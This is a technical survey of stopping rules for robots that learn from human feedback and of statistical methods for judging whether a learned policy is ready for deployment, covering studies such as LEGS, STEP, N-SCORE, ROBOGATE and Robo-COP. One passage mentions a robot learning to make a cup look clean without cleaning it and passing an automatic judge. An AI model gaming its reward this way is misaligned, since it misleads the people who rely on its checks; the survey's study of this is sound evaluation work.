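| The estimate has reached what the person wants | The feedback has a steady bias |
| The behaviour has stopped changing | It is stuck at a poor local optimum |
| Measured performance has levelled off | The measure reflects an outdated goal |
| The teacher has stopped objecting | The teacher gave up |

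Parameters can stop moving before they reach the goal if the steps shrink too quickly. In the earlier example, steps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on closed only half of the gap.

Engineers can check whether the robot's estimate matches the person's feedback, but not whether it matches what the person wants. Ana, the teacher, gives an 8 to a press that deserves a 6, so the robot ends up estimating 8 no matter how many ratings she gives.

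Behaviour can settle too early. An arm that passes a pitcher on the left may have a much shorter route on the right, but it stays on the left because every small change to its current route takes it closer to the pitcher and earns criticism. The convergence proofs for COACH and E-COACH do not rule this out.

A flat performance curve is good evidence of convergence only if the performance measure reflects what users currently want. For example, a robot that lays the table may be scored on whether it puts the knives beside the plates. It may succeed 95% of the time for months, even though its users, the parents of a toddler, now want the knives in the middle of the table. The parents may even have stopped complaining because they find it quicker to move the knives themselves.

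### Why an estimate can't settle on a moving target

With a fixed step size, every noisy rating moves the estimate a little, so it never settles. The classical solution is to shrink the steps slowly, for example to 1/t for rating number t. These step sizes have an infinite sum, so the estimate can reach the target from any starting point, but their squares have a finite sum, so the effect of the noise fades.

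Shrinking the steps works only if the teacher's standard stays fixed. If the standard keeps moving, the steps eventually become too small to keep up. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the estimate in the earlier example trailed the standard by 0.10 on average. If the noise follows a bell curve, then 95% of the time the estimate is between 0.55 behind the standard and 0.35 ahead of it.

When a teacher's standard drifts, an engineer can claim at most that the robot's error stays within a certain bound as long as the standard changes no faster than a certain rate. This claim holds only while feedback continues, because the standard can keep changing after the robot stops learning.

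### What studies do in practice

Many studies stop teaching when a set budget runs out. In *MoE-DAgger* (2026), people corrected a Franka arm in two pushing tasks, with a budget for the time they spent controlling it. The researchers kept 113 seconds of corrections for their own method in one task and 128 seconds in the other. Rejected attempts did not count towards the budget, so it understates people's effort. A budget helps researchers compare methods fairly, but it ends the teaching whether or not the robot has learned the task.

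Even when researchers set a performance target, teaching often reaches a limit on the number of rounds first. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), an AI agent revised a robot's program until it met a target on validation tests or ran out of rounds. With a limit of three rounds, 54% of runs ran out of rounds and 46% met the target. With a limit of six, used mostly in runs without expert-written skills, 76% ran out. In 36% of the three-round runs, the program met the target before the agent had revised anything, so meeting the target did not prove learning.

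Other studies count recent successes. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) defined convergence as five successful attempts in a row. They needed the rule only to make videos of robots learning, but it would be a weak test of whether a robot is ready. A robot that succeeds half the time will manage five in a row after 62 attempts on average. In one of their tasks, the box always started in the same place, so five successes were no evidence that the robot could push it from anywhere else.

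*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) separately reports the number of training runs that converged, the success rate in training and the success rate in evaluation, which is better because readers can see when they differ.

In many interactive studies, the trainer decides, as in the TurtleBot and Tetris experiments.

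### How people judge that a robot has learned

Letting the teacher decide when to stop works only if the teacher can tell what the robot has learned. Hilpert and colleagues showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. After clips from the early, middle and late stages of training, people estimated how much of the task each robot had learned. Their estimates rose over time. They also thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the pushing robot later, which matched the rewards the robots earned.

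But both robots improved, and viewers may have expected later clips to look better, so the study can't show whether people would notice that a robot had stopped learning. The illusions of learning that Dallas and colleagues describe suggest that people might not notice.

*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) uses the same participants' answers to another question, how they would help the robot in each video. Some would have left it alone because they thought it had mastered the task, others because they wanted to see whether it could manage without them or because they had run out of ideas. One person wrote, "I have reached the end of my wisdom." A teacher may therefore be silent for reasons other than satisfaction or fatigue.

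Some participants compared the robot with its own past performance, and others with what the task required. A teacher who judges by improvement may be satisfied with a robot that still fails. Participants could not intervene, though, so the study shows only what people say they would do, and real teaching may differ.

A robot can make it easier to decide when to stop teaching by showing what it has learned. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a robot arm learned people's preferences by asking them to choose between two motions. One version chose the questions that would give it the most information. The other also tried to show motions that matched what it had learned. If this second version had learned where to put a dish but not how high to carry it, both motions would end in the same place but differ in height.

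Ten people taught both versions to stack dishes and could stop after any question, up to a limit of 12. The researchers considered the arm ready when its regret fell below 0.2, which usually took two to four questions. People stopped after about six questions with the version that revealed what the arm had learned, but nobody stopped before the limit with the other version. Ten people in an earlier test had seen no significant difference between the behaviours the two versions learned, so the other version's questions probably made people doubt it.

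One participant changed their preferences several times, which made it unclear when the arm was ready. The researchers' proof that the questions become more revealing over time assumes fixed preferences and consistent answers.

### Stopping when questions cost too much

The robot can also decide for itself when to stop asking questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) assigns a cost to each question and proves that, on average, the best time to stop is when no remaining question is worth more than its cost.

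This rule saves the teacher's time but doesn't test whether the robot has learned enough. If the teacher gives the wrong answer one time in five, at random, a choice between two clips provides at most 0.28 bits of information. If the teacher's effort in answering is treated as equal to 0.3 bits, the robot should never ask anything under this rule, however little it knows.

### Stopping when the possible loss is small

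Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule that estimates how bad the robot's policy could be. The teacher demonstrates the right action in one situation after another. The robot assumes that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features it already knows, and that the teacher shows action a in state s with a probability proportional to

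exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q assumes that the best policy follows the action, and β measures the teacher's reliability, as in Bobu and colleagues' model. With this formula, the robot can work out how probable each possible reward function is, given the demonstrations. For any one of these functions, it can calculate the normalized loss of its policy:

loss = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

Each V is the expected value of a policy under that reward function. A loss of 0 means the robot's policy is as good as the best one, and a loss of 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The division matters because doubling every reward would double the difference in value without changing which behaviour is best.

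After each demonstration, the robot does the following:

1. Update the probabilities of the reward functions.
2. Plan the best policy for the most probable one.
3. Draw a large sample of reward functions, in proportion to their probabilities.
4. Calculate the policy's loss under each function in the sample.
5. Sort the losses and find a value that is very likely to be at or above the true 95th percentile.
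6. Stop if this value is no higher than the chosen threshold. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

The fifth step allows for a sample that happens to contain too few unfavourable reward functions. With 100 functions, Trinh and colleagues' formula sets the bound at the 99th smallest loss rather than the 95th, which gives 95% confidence that the bound is high enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup past a laptop by three routes. The person scores each route as its length plus w times its closeness to the laptop, and prefers lower scores, but the robot isn't given w.

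| Route | Length | Closeness | Cost if w = 0.2 | Cost if w = 1 | Cost if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 5 | 13 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The most probable value is w = 1, so the robot plans to take the middle route. If the true w is 1, the loss is 0. If it is 0.2, the short route is better by 0.4. A random choice of route has an average cost of 2.67, which is 0.87 more than the best, so the loss is 0.4 / 0.87 = 0.46. If w is 3, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.30.

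The next table shows how 100 sampled values of w might be distributed as the demonstrations accumulate. The threshold is 0.1.

| Demonstrations | Loss of 0 | Loss of 0.30 | Loss of 0.46 | 95th smallest | 99th smallest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 12 | 8 | 0.46 | 0.46 | Continue |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.46 | Continue |
| 6 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stop |

The robot plans the middle route at every stage. A rule that stops teaching once the policy has stayed the same for two demonstrations would have stopped it after the fourth, when a loss of 0.46 was still plausible.

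### How the loss rule compares

Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones in four simulated tasks. One stops when the policy has not changed for a set number of demonstrations. The other holds out every few demonstrations and stops when the policy agrees with all those held out. They scored each rule by F1, which is 1 if the rule makes no mistakes and lower if the rule stops too early or fails to stop when the policy is good enough.

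In two tasks with a limited number of situations, the loss rule scored close to 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than testing on a held-out set. The unchanged-policy rule, which waits for the policy to stop changing, needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the loss rule but scored much lower. A policy can stay the same just because several demonstrations in a row contain the same information. In two tasks with continuous motion, the loss rule needed fewer demonstrations than either of the other methods. Overall, its F1 scores were significantly higher than the unchanged-policy rule's but not significantly different from those obtained with a held-out set.

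Eleven people then taught simulated agents in two of the tasks without knowing which rule was in use.

| Measure | Loss rule | Unchanged policy | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: situations demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: rating of the final policy, out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: situations demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating of the final policy, out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

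The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The study therefore gives good evidence that the rule saves effort, but not that people prefer the policies it produces. Its threshold of 0.3 was also lenient, since it lets a policy fall short of the best policy by up to 30% of the gap between the best policy and random actions. Random driving is very bad, so a policy could meet this threshold and still drive much worse than the best one.

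The rule is at least practical, whereas an older mathematical bound would have required about 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 on similar grid tasks. The rule's drawback is the computation it needs, because the robot has to find the best policy for every sampled reward function after each demonstration.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the expected number of demonstrations a robot needs before its regret is probably below a chosen limit. The robot chooses where each demonstration starts, and the person may make mistakes. The proof requires a fixed reward, a known β and full knowledge of how the robot's actions affect its surroundings.

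They also show why a robot shouldn't wait for its teacher to become predictable. An earlier method asked for demonstrations wherever the person's next actions were hardest to predict. One test used a grid with a "jail" that the agent could not leave, so every action there was equally bad. The simulated expert acted at random in the jail, so the method kept asking for demonstrations there without learning anything.

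### LEGS: stopping on a lower bound for success

A robot that can measure its own success doesn't need to infer a reward. In *LEGS*, Fu, Danielczuk and colleagues (2021) had robots practise picking up awkwardly shaped objects without a human teacher. Each object can come to rest in several poses. For each pose, the robot starts with 100 promising grasps out of about 2,000, counts their successes and failures, and regularly replaces those that are very likely to be poor.

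The user sets a required success rate. To decide whether it has reached that rate, the robot takes the estimated success rate of the best grasp for each pose it has seen. It then draws 3,000 plausible sets of probabilities for how the object will land. Each set includes some chance of an unseen pose, in which the robot assumes it will fail. This gives 3,000 possible overall success rates, and the robot stops when their 5th percentile reaches the required rate.

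Suppose an object has landed in one pose 30 times and in a second pose 10 times, and the best grasps for these poses have estimated success rates of 90% and 80%. The overall success rate averages about 85%, but its 5th percentile is about 81%. The robot would stop if the user required 80% and continue if the user required 85%.

In simulations with 14 objects, the lower bound was correct 95.8% of the time and on average only 2.97% below the true success rate. The pessimistic assumption about unseen poses may explain why the bound did this well even though its formula treats the estimated success rate of each grasp as exact.

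Fu and colleagues found that LEGS may settle on a suboptimal grasp when an object has many good ones. This is consistent with the stopping rule, which only checks whether the robot is good enough. They tested LEGS on three physical objects but evaluated the stopping rule only in simulation.

### The fabric study: stopping when policies agree

*Learning Switching Criteria for Sim2Real Transfer of Robotic Fabric Manipulation Policies* (Sharma, Novoseller and colleagues, 2022) studied when to move a policy from simulation to a physical robot. The robot learned to smooth a crumpled cloth by imitating a program rather than a person. Training ran for up to 200 rounds, each adding ten demonstrations.

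The researchers tracked reward in simulation and uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by training five policies on different samples of the demonstrations and comparing the policies' actions. For each quantity, one rule stopped training when the quantity reached a set value, and another when it levelled off. The researchers then tested each policy four times on a physical robot.

| Stopping rule | Round | Final fabric coverage (± standard error) |
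|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty reaches a set value | 111 | 93.7% ± 0.4 |
| Uncertainty levels off | 117 | 87.2% ± 3.2 |
| Reward reaches a set value | 171 | 87.5% ± 5.1 |
| Reward levels off | 153 | 86.8% ± 3.7 |
| No early stop | 200 | 88.0% ± 4.8 |

The cloth covered about 50% of its full area at the start, so all five policies worked. The two uncertainty rules saved more than 40% of the training without an obvious loss of quality. But the table can't show which rule is best. The policies from rounds 111 and 117 differ by 6.5 points, even though they are only six rounds of training apart, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may partly reflect noise in the training.

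The researchers had also tuned the rules on simulation data in which the reward had already levelled off. Someone with a new task would first have to produce such data, which would use up some of the savings. Measuring uncertainty also requires training five policies instead of one.

### What contradictions and drift do to each rule

LEGS and the fabric study had no human teacher, so neither tested its stopping rule on contradictory or drifting feedback. The table shows what would happen if a person supplied the demonstrations or judged the successes.

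| Stopping rule | Contradictory feedback | Drifting feedback | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | May end before errors average out | Ends on schedule regardless | The same amount of teaching is always enough |
| Five successes in a row | One wrong label can break or complete a streak | Old and new standards can count towards one streak | "Success" is correct and keeps its meaning |
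| Teacher's own check | A careless check can pass a bad policy | Approval applies only to the current standard | The teacher judges reliably and wants the same thing later |
| Unchanged policy | The policy may keep changing | Old feedback can hold the policy still | A stable policy is a good one |
| Held-out set | One wrong demonstration can prevent stopping | Old demonstrations conflict with new ones | Every held-out demonstration is still right |
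| Cost of questions | Less informative answers can end teaching early | Old answers make new questions look unnecessary | Past answers remain valid |
| Bound on loss | Tolerates some random errors but not a steady bias | Treats old and new goals as one | One fixed reward explains everything |
| Bound on success (LEGS) | Wrong labels distort the success rates | Old successes hide new failures | Each grasp's success rate is fixed |
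| Agreement between policies | Policies can agree on a bad compromise | Policies can agree on an outdated goal | Agreement means correctness |
| Reward in simulation | Doesn't detect errors in the reward itself | Keeps measuring the old goal | The simulated reward is what the person wants |

The held-out set is especially sensitive to random mistakes. In Trinh and colleagues' grid task, 14% of people's demonstrations were suboptimal. If errors are independent, a held-out set of ten demonstrations has a 22% chance of containing no suboptimal ones, so a policy that always chose the best action would usually fail the test.

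The bound on loss is more tolerant. In a small simulation, the rate of wrongly judging the teaching sufficient stayed below 5% until about 20% of demonstrations were suboptimal. A steady bias is more dangerous because it can make the robot confident in the wrong reward. Suppose the person's true w is 1, but they always demonstrate as if it were 3. The robot takes the long route and calculates a loss of 0. The true loss is 1, so the route is no better than a random choice.

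Inconsistent feedback could make LEGS stop too late or too soon. If a person mislabels 10% of attempts at random, a grasp that works 90% of the time appears to work only 82% of the time, so the robot may practise for longer than necessary. If a lenient person counts a third of failures as successes, a grasp that works 70% of the time appears to work 80% of the time, and the robot may stop too soon. Drift can also make the recorded rate too high. If a grasp has succeeded 90 times in 100 and the person then raises their standard so that only half of the attempts count, the recorded rate is still 77% after 50 more attempts.

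Policies can even agree on an action that none of the demonstrators took. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass a pitcher on the left and half on the right. The fabric study trained its five policies to minimize the squared difference from the demonstrated action. Policies trained this way tend towards the average of the two routes, which leads straight into the pitcher, and with enough demonstrations all five could agree on it.

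None of these rules checks whether the teacher's standard has changed since teaching stopped. A robot could check by occasionally asking again about old recordings, as in the table-laying example. Some answers will change even if the standard hasn't, as about 24% did for Yu and colleagues' binary raters. If each answer changes independently at that rate, a teacher with a fixed standard would change six or more answers out of ten only about 1.5% of the time, so six changes would be a good reason to resume teaching. A teacher whose standard had completely reversed would change that many about 94% of the time. A change only in where the knives should go would affect only answers about recordings that show knives, so the robot would also need to choose recordings that cover the things most likely to have changed.

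## Testing whether a policy is ready for deployment

A robot's behaviour can stop changing after it has learned the wrong thing, and a robot that satisfies its teacher may still fail for someone else. Calling a policy ready means predicting how the robot will behave later, possibly in a different room and for different people. To support that prediction, testers need to define success before testing, test in conditions like those of use, and rely on judgements that were not used in training.

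### Why a settled policy may not be ready

People who watch the same attempt can disagree about whether it succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three team members watched the same robot. It poured ice into a sink, hesitated with the cup above the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of them thought the robot had failed and one thought it had succeeded. A rule that the cup must end up standing would have settled the question. Testers who write the rule after seeing the results may unknowingly choose one that favours the robot.

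The rule also has to cover retries. *LEAF* (2026) tests AI models that control robots directly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50.0% of cases on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts. In 34 of the 40 tasks, however, everything was put back in its starting position before each retry, which would not happen in a home.

Even a precise rule can measure the wrong thing. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) lists the mistakes that led its project to withdraw nine claims, including an outcome measure that rewarded a robot for standing still.

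Small changes in test conditions can sharply reduce a policy's success rate. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts, but after someone reorganized the lab, it failed all eight attempts from the same starting arrangements. If the reorganization had made no difference, the chance of all 13 successes falling among the first 20 attempts would be only about 0.2%. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, cite a result from the LIBERO-Plus test suite in which moving the camera cut a policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%.

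Good scores from the feedback source that trained a policy are weak evidence that the policy is ready, because a test that uses the same source can miss the same faults. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to make a cup look clean without cleaning it. The automatic judge that rewarded this in training would also pass it in testing. For the final test, they recommend a different judge, other sensors or a sample of human judgements.

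Testers can also inflate a policy's score by using the same test to choose the policy and to measure it. Suppose an engineer saves ten versions of a policy during training, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tests each one 20 times. About half the time, at least one version will succeed 19 or 20 times. The engineer will pick that version and report a success rate of at least 95%, even though its true rate is still 80%. The chosen version therefore needs a new test.

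### Whose standard counts

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the success criterion and that someone else do the scoring, which makes gaps in the wording easier to notice. They also advise against letting the person who gave the demonstrations do the scoring, since that person knows how to set up the scene so that the robot does well.

When the teacher's standard has changed, the testers have to decide which standard to use. If they are testing whether a button went down, the teacher's opinion shouldn't matter. For a robot that lays the table, the relevant standard is what the family wants now, even if most of the training feedback reflects what they wanted last year. The testers could ask everyone who will use the robot what they want, record the answer with a date, and test against that version. If family members disagree, the testers should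 report a separate result for each person's standard, because an average could hide the fact that the robot always fails one of them.

If the standard changes again during testing, the testers can rescore earlier attempts from video. Video shows where the knives ended up, but not how hard the gripper squeezed a glass. Rescoring also gives the testers another chance to choose a rule that produces the result they want, so they should settle the new wording before watching the recordings.

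### How many successes are enough

Suppose the robot lays the table correctly 20 times out of 20. A robot with a true success rate of p would do this with probability p²⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.861. At any lower rate, a perfect run would be even less likely. The result therefore supports a success rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. For n flawless trials, the general formula is

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

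| Flawless trials | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Gao and colleagues give a lower bound of 83.2% for 20 flawless trials because they use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided interval suits a readiness test better because only the lower bound on reliability matters.

Requiring 59 flawless trials protects users from bad policies but also rejects many good ones. A policy that works 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing. Allowing one failure in 93 trials supports the same 95% bound and raises that policy's chance of passing to 76%. Testers have to choose this rule in advance, because switching to it after a failure under the 59-trial rule gives a bad policy two chances to pass.

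The bound applies to the failure rate the scorer records. If a lenient scorer counts a third of failures as successes, 59 recorded successes suggest that the recorded failure rate is probably below 5%, but the real rate could be as high as 7.5%.

A changing standard reduces the number of useful trials. If a robot completes 30 flawless trials under the old standard and 30 under the new one, only the second 30 count directly towards the new standard, and they support a success rate of about 90%. The tester can't combine the two sets to claim 95%.

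The formula also assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions of use. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both always succeeded from three arrangements and mostly failed from another. More repeats from the same five arrangements would reveal little about a sixth. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of trials. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* reports an extreme case in which 3,200 overlapping recordings came from only four independent ones.

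### Telling two policies apart

An engineer often has to decide whether a retrained policy is better than the current one. This is harder than evaluating a single policy because both success rates are uncertain. Gao and colleagues calculate that it takes about 356 trials per policy to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. With that many trials, the test has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good policies and an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference. Telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 trials per policy, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

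With only 20 trials each, a policy that succeeds 60% of the time will outscore one that succeeds 70% of the time in about one test out of five. An engineer who always keeps the winner will regularly replace a good policy with a worse one.

### Stopping a test early

The 5% error rate of an ordinary statistical test holds only if the evaluator checks the result once, after a number of trials chosen in advance. Few laboratories can run 356 trials per policy, so an evaluator may instead run 20, check the result, and continue if it is unclear. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator checks five times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%. The chance rises because an evaluator who stops at the first significant result never runs the later trials that might have offset a lucky streak.

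Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called STEP for success-or-failure results. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials per policy and an acceptable risk of a false alarm, such as 50 trials and 5%. STEP spreads that risk evenly across the trials, so this example allows 0.1 percentage points per trial and a total of 2 points by trial 20.

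Before testing starts, STEP calculates how likely two equally good policies would be to reach each possible pair of success counts after each trial without an earlier stop. It then marks the pairs at which the evaluator can stop and declare a winner, choosing as many as the risk budget allows. If the results never reach one of these pairs, the test ends without a decision.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to results from physical robots. The number of trials it needed depended partly on the maximum set in advance, which ranged from 50 to 500 in the first two comparisons.

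| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy or condition | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning a spill with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate with more or fewer distractions | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Putting a carrot on a plate with two different policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

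Settling the carrot comparisons would take, by one estimate, at most about 500 trials if the measured rates are the true ones. On a set of three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than two earlier sequential methods, which needed 554 and 578. It did no better than those methods on the easy towel comparison, so its advantage is in harder cases.

### Scoring partial success

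A robot that places every item except one spoon gets the same failure mark as a robot that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a sequential test called N-SCORE that can use scores between 0 and 1. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After one trial of each policy, it applies the update

X ← X × (1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's score, and ξ, between 0 and 1, controls how much a single result counts. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as it goes, using only earlier trials. For a false-alarm risk of 5%, the evaluator can stop and declare the new policy better once X reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

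Suppose ξ stays at 0.5. Each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, X grows by half, so eight such results in a row take it from 1 to about 25.6. If both fail, X doesn't change. With partial scores of 0.75 for the new policy and 0.25 for the old one, X grows by a quarter, even though neither policy finished the task.

X behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and can never go into debt. If the new policy is no better than the old one, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so X does not grow on average. X then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the evaluator checks.

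This limits the chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. Snyder and colleagues' theorem, as printed, instead limits the chance that a declared improvement is false, which their argument doesn't establish. Suppose one new policy in ten is better than the old one, and a test detects 80% of real improvements with a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 1,000 new policies, it would approve 80 that are better and 45 that aren't, so 36% of the approved policies would be no better than the old ones.

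Snyder and colleagues tested the method on existing results from long manipulation tasks. The totals below include the trials of both policies, and any comparison that ended without a decision is counted at its full number of trials.

| Setting | All trials | STEP with success or failure | N-SCORE with partial scores | Older sequential method with partial scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 | 604 |
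| Physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 | 260 |

The older method did about as well with the same scores, so most of the savings here came from scoring partial progress, not from N-SCORE. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on continuous scores from a large set of real robot trials, where it separated four policies with 1,419 trials. The older method used 1,881 trials and could not separate two of the policies.

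Partial scores show how close a policy came to completing a task, which success rates do not. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' pancake task, one policy flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts but completed the whole task only four times. That progress matters to a developer, but a user needs the whole task done. Partial scores are therefore better for choosing which policy to develop than for showing that a policy is ready.

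Measuring speed also gives more information per trial. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) recorded how long a robot took to move each object between bins. In two comparisons, 25 to 30 trials per policy with each type of object were enough to detect a difference that success rates at a fixed time limit missed. The method shows that two policies behave differently, but the evaluator still has to decide whether a fast, unreliable policy is better than a slow, reliable one. The best policy took about seven times as long per operation as a person controlling the same robot.

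### What researchers report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend several practices for comparing policies on physical robots:

- Define success in detail before the first trial.
- Match the starting conditions, using marks on the table or a photograph laid over the camera image.
- Alternate between policies in one session without telling the evaluator which one is running.
- Use the same evaluators throughout, and choose people who did not demonstrate the task.
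- Report the number of trials, the conditions, the kinds of failure and a statistical analysis.

Alternating between the policies protects the comparison from changes such as the lab reorganization. If testers run one policy on Monday and the other on Thursday, a difference in the results may be due to a change in lighting rather than to the policies.

Later audits suggest that many researchers don't follow this advice. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent papers and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was typical. None of the 13 included confidence intervals or paired tests. In the one recent exception Arkhangelskiy found, evaluators ran 50 to 200 trials per condition without knowing which policy they were watching. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that measuring even one success rate takes about 100 physical trials, which gives a margin of error of at most about ten percentage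 points.

Large projects can also leave out basic information. RoboArena, in which seven institutions compare policies without knowing which is which, has run thousands of trials, but according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, its results don't include confidence intervals or the number of trials for each policy. None of the policies audited in *RoboSeed* (2026) had complete results from at least three independent training runs. A buyer may need evidence about only one trained policy, but a developer who plans to retrain it also needs to know how much the results vary between runs.

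*NoTVLA* (2025) omits confidence intervals to save space and describes its 20-trial tests on physical robots as "deployment sanity checks". That description is fair as long as readers don't take the results as evidence that the policy is ready for deployment.

*LEAF* shows that better reporting is practical. It gives confidence intervals based on 120 cases per model and accounts for those cases coming from only 40 tasks. Its analysis found no significant difference between the first-attempt rates of GPT-6 Astra (50.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (47.5%).

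### ROBOGATE: a pass-or-fail gate

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, proposes a gate that a policy must pass in simulation before it controls a robot that picks up and places objects. The policy has to meet all five of these thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Average time per attempt | At most 1.1 times the baseline |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
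| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline |

Kim also calculates a combined score out of 100, but one policy scored 49 despite failing all 68 test scenarios, because it never hit anything and finished each attempt quickly. A policy should therefore have to meet every threshold separately.

The zero-collision threshold is also weaker than it sounds. A policy that has no collisions in 68 independent attempts could still have a true collision rate as high as 4.3%, at 95% confidence.

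ROBOGATE's other part looks for conditions in which a robot starts to fail. Kim tested a scripted controller, not a learned policy, in two stages:

1. Run 10,000 simulations on each of two robot arms, spread evenly over conditions such as the object's weight, its friction and the number of obstacles.
2. Divide each condition's range into ten parts, find the parts where the success rate was between 30% and 70%, and run another 10,000 simulations there on one of the arms.

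The second stage concentrates on the boundary between success and failure, where another trial is most informative. Using these results, Kim fitted a formula for the friction μ at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m in kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

For a 0.1 kg object, this gives 0.43. For a 1 kg object it gives 0.82, although Kim reports 0.62.

Kim suggests turning this kind of boundary into an operating rule, such as using the robot only with objects whose friction is above 0.49. But at that friction the robot succeeds only about half the time, far below the gate's threshold of 92%. Under the same fitted model, reaching 92% with a 0.1 kg object would require friction of about 1.11, close to the highest value tested. The search is useful for finding dangerous conditions, but a safe operating limit has to be well inside the boundary.

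Kim also tested seven learned policies, and all of them failed every scenario, including one that had succeeded in 97.65% of tests in another simulator. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator, but the objects, cameras and tables were different too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, a policy can score highly in one setting and fail every test in another. Kim has not yet checked the predicted failure boundaries on a physical robot.

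### What the thresholds rest on

Kim states that the thresholds come from industrial safety standards but doesn't show how. The standards that Gao and colleagues describe deal mainly with physical hazards. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their applications, ISO/TS 15066 covers industrial robots that work alongside people, and ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots. Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot can keep a protective distance that allows for its reaction and stopping time, or limit the force of any contact.

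The requirements that Gao and colleagues describe do not include a minimum success rate or a number of test trials, so it is unclear how Kim could have derived a 92% grasp rate or a 3% drop rate from them. Kim also writes that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 offer limited guidance on validating learned policies, but cites the 2011 edition of ISO 10218.

Physical limits matter because ordinary trials are a poor way to rule out rare accidents. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts without an injury. A separate controller that reliably detects a nearby hand and slows the arm can protect people even if the policy has learned something wrong.

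Gao and colleagues write that conformity with the standards has to be assessed for the complete system under its operating conditions, so passing a test for one component isn't enough. This is difficult for robots that keep learning, because each update changes part of the system that the assessors examined.

### Robo-COP: testing every update

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, describe a system called Robo-COP that tests each update while the robot works. A language model directs the robot, using both scripted movements and a learned policy. AI judges pick out the skills that worked, even in failed attempts, and another model decides when there is enough material to retrain the policy. Robo-COP then tests the new version:

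1. Use the new policy for a limited number of attempts and keep the old one as a fallback. The limit was 25 attempts in simulation and 10 on a physical robot.
2. Check that overall success is no more than ten percentage points below the old policy's recent rate.
3. Check that skills gained in earlier updates have not become more than ten points less reliable, if there is enough data.
4. Have a language model review whether the new policy performed the skills it was retrained for.
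5. Adopt the new policy if it passes every check, and otherwise return to the old one.

The fourth step is necessary because the fallback can rescue a failed attempt, making a bad update look successful. Robo-COP also discards an update if the robot used it in fewer than five attempts.

Zhang and colleagues compared Robo-COP with the same system without policy updates on three physical tasks. Each robot had 50 attempts to learn, followed by 20 separate tests.

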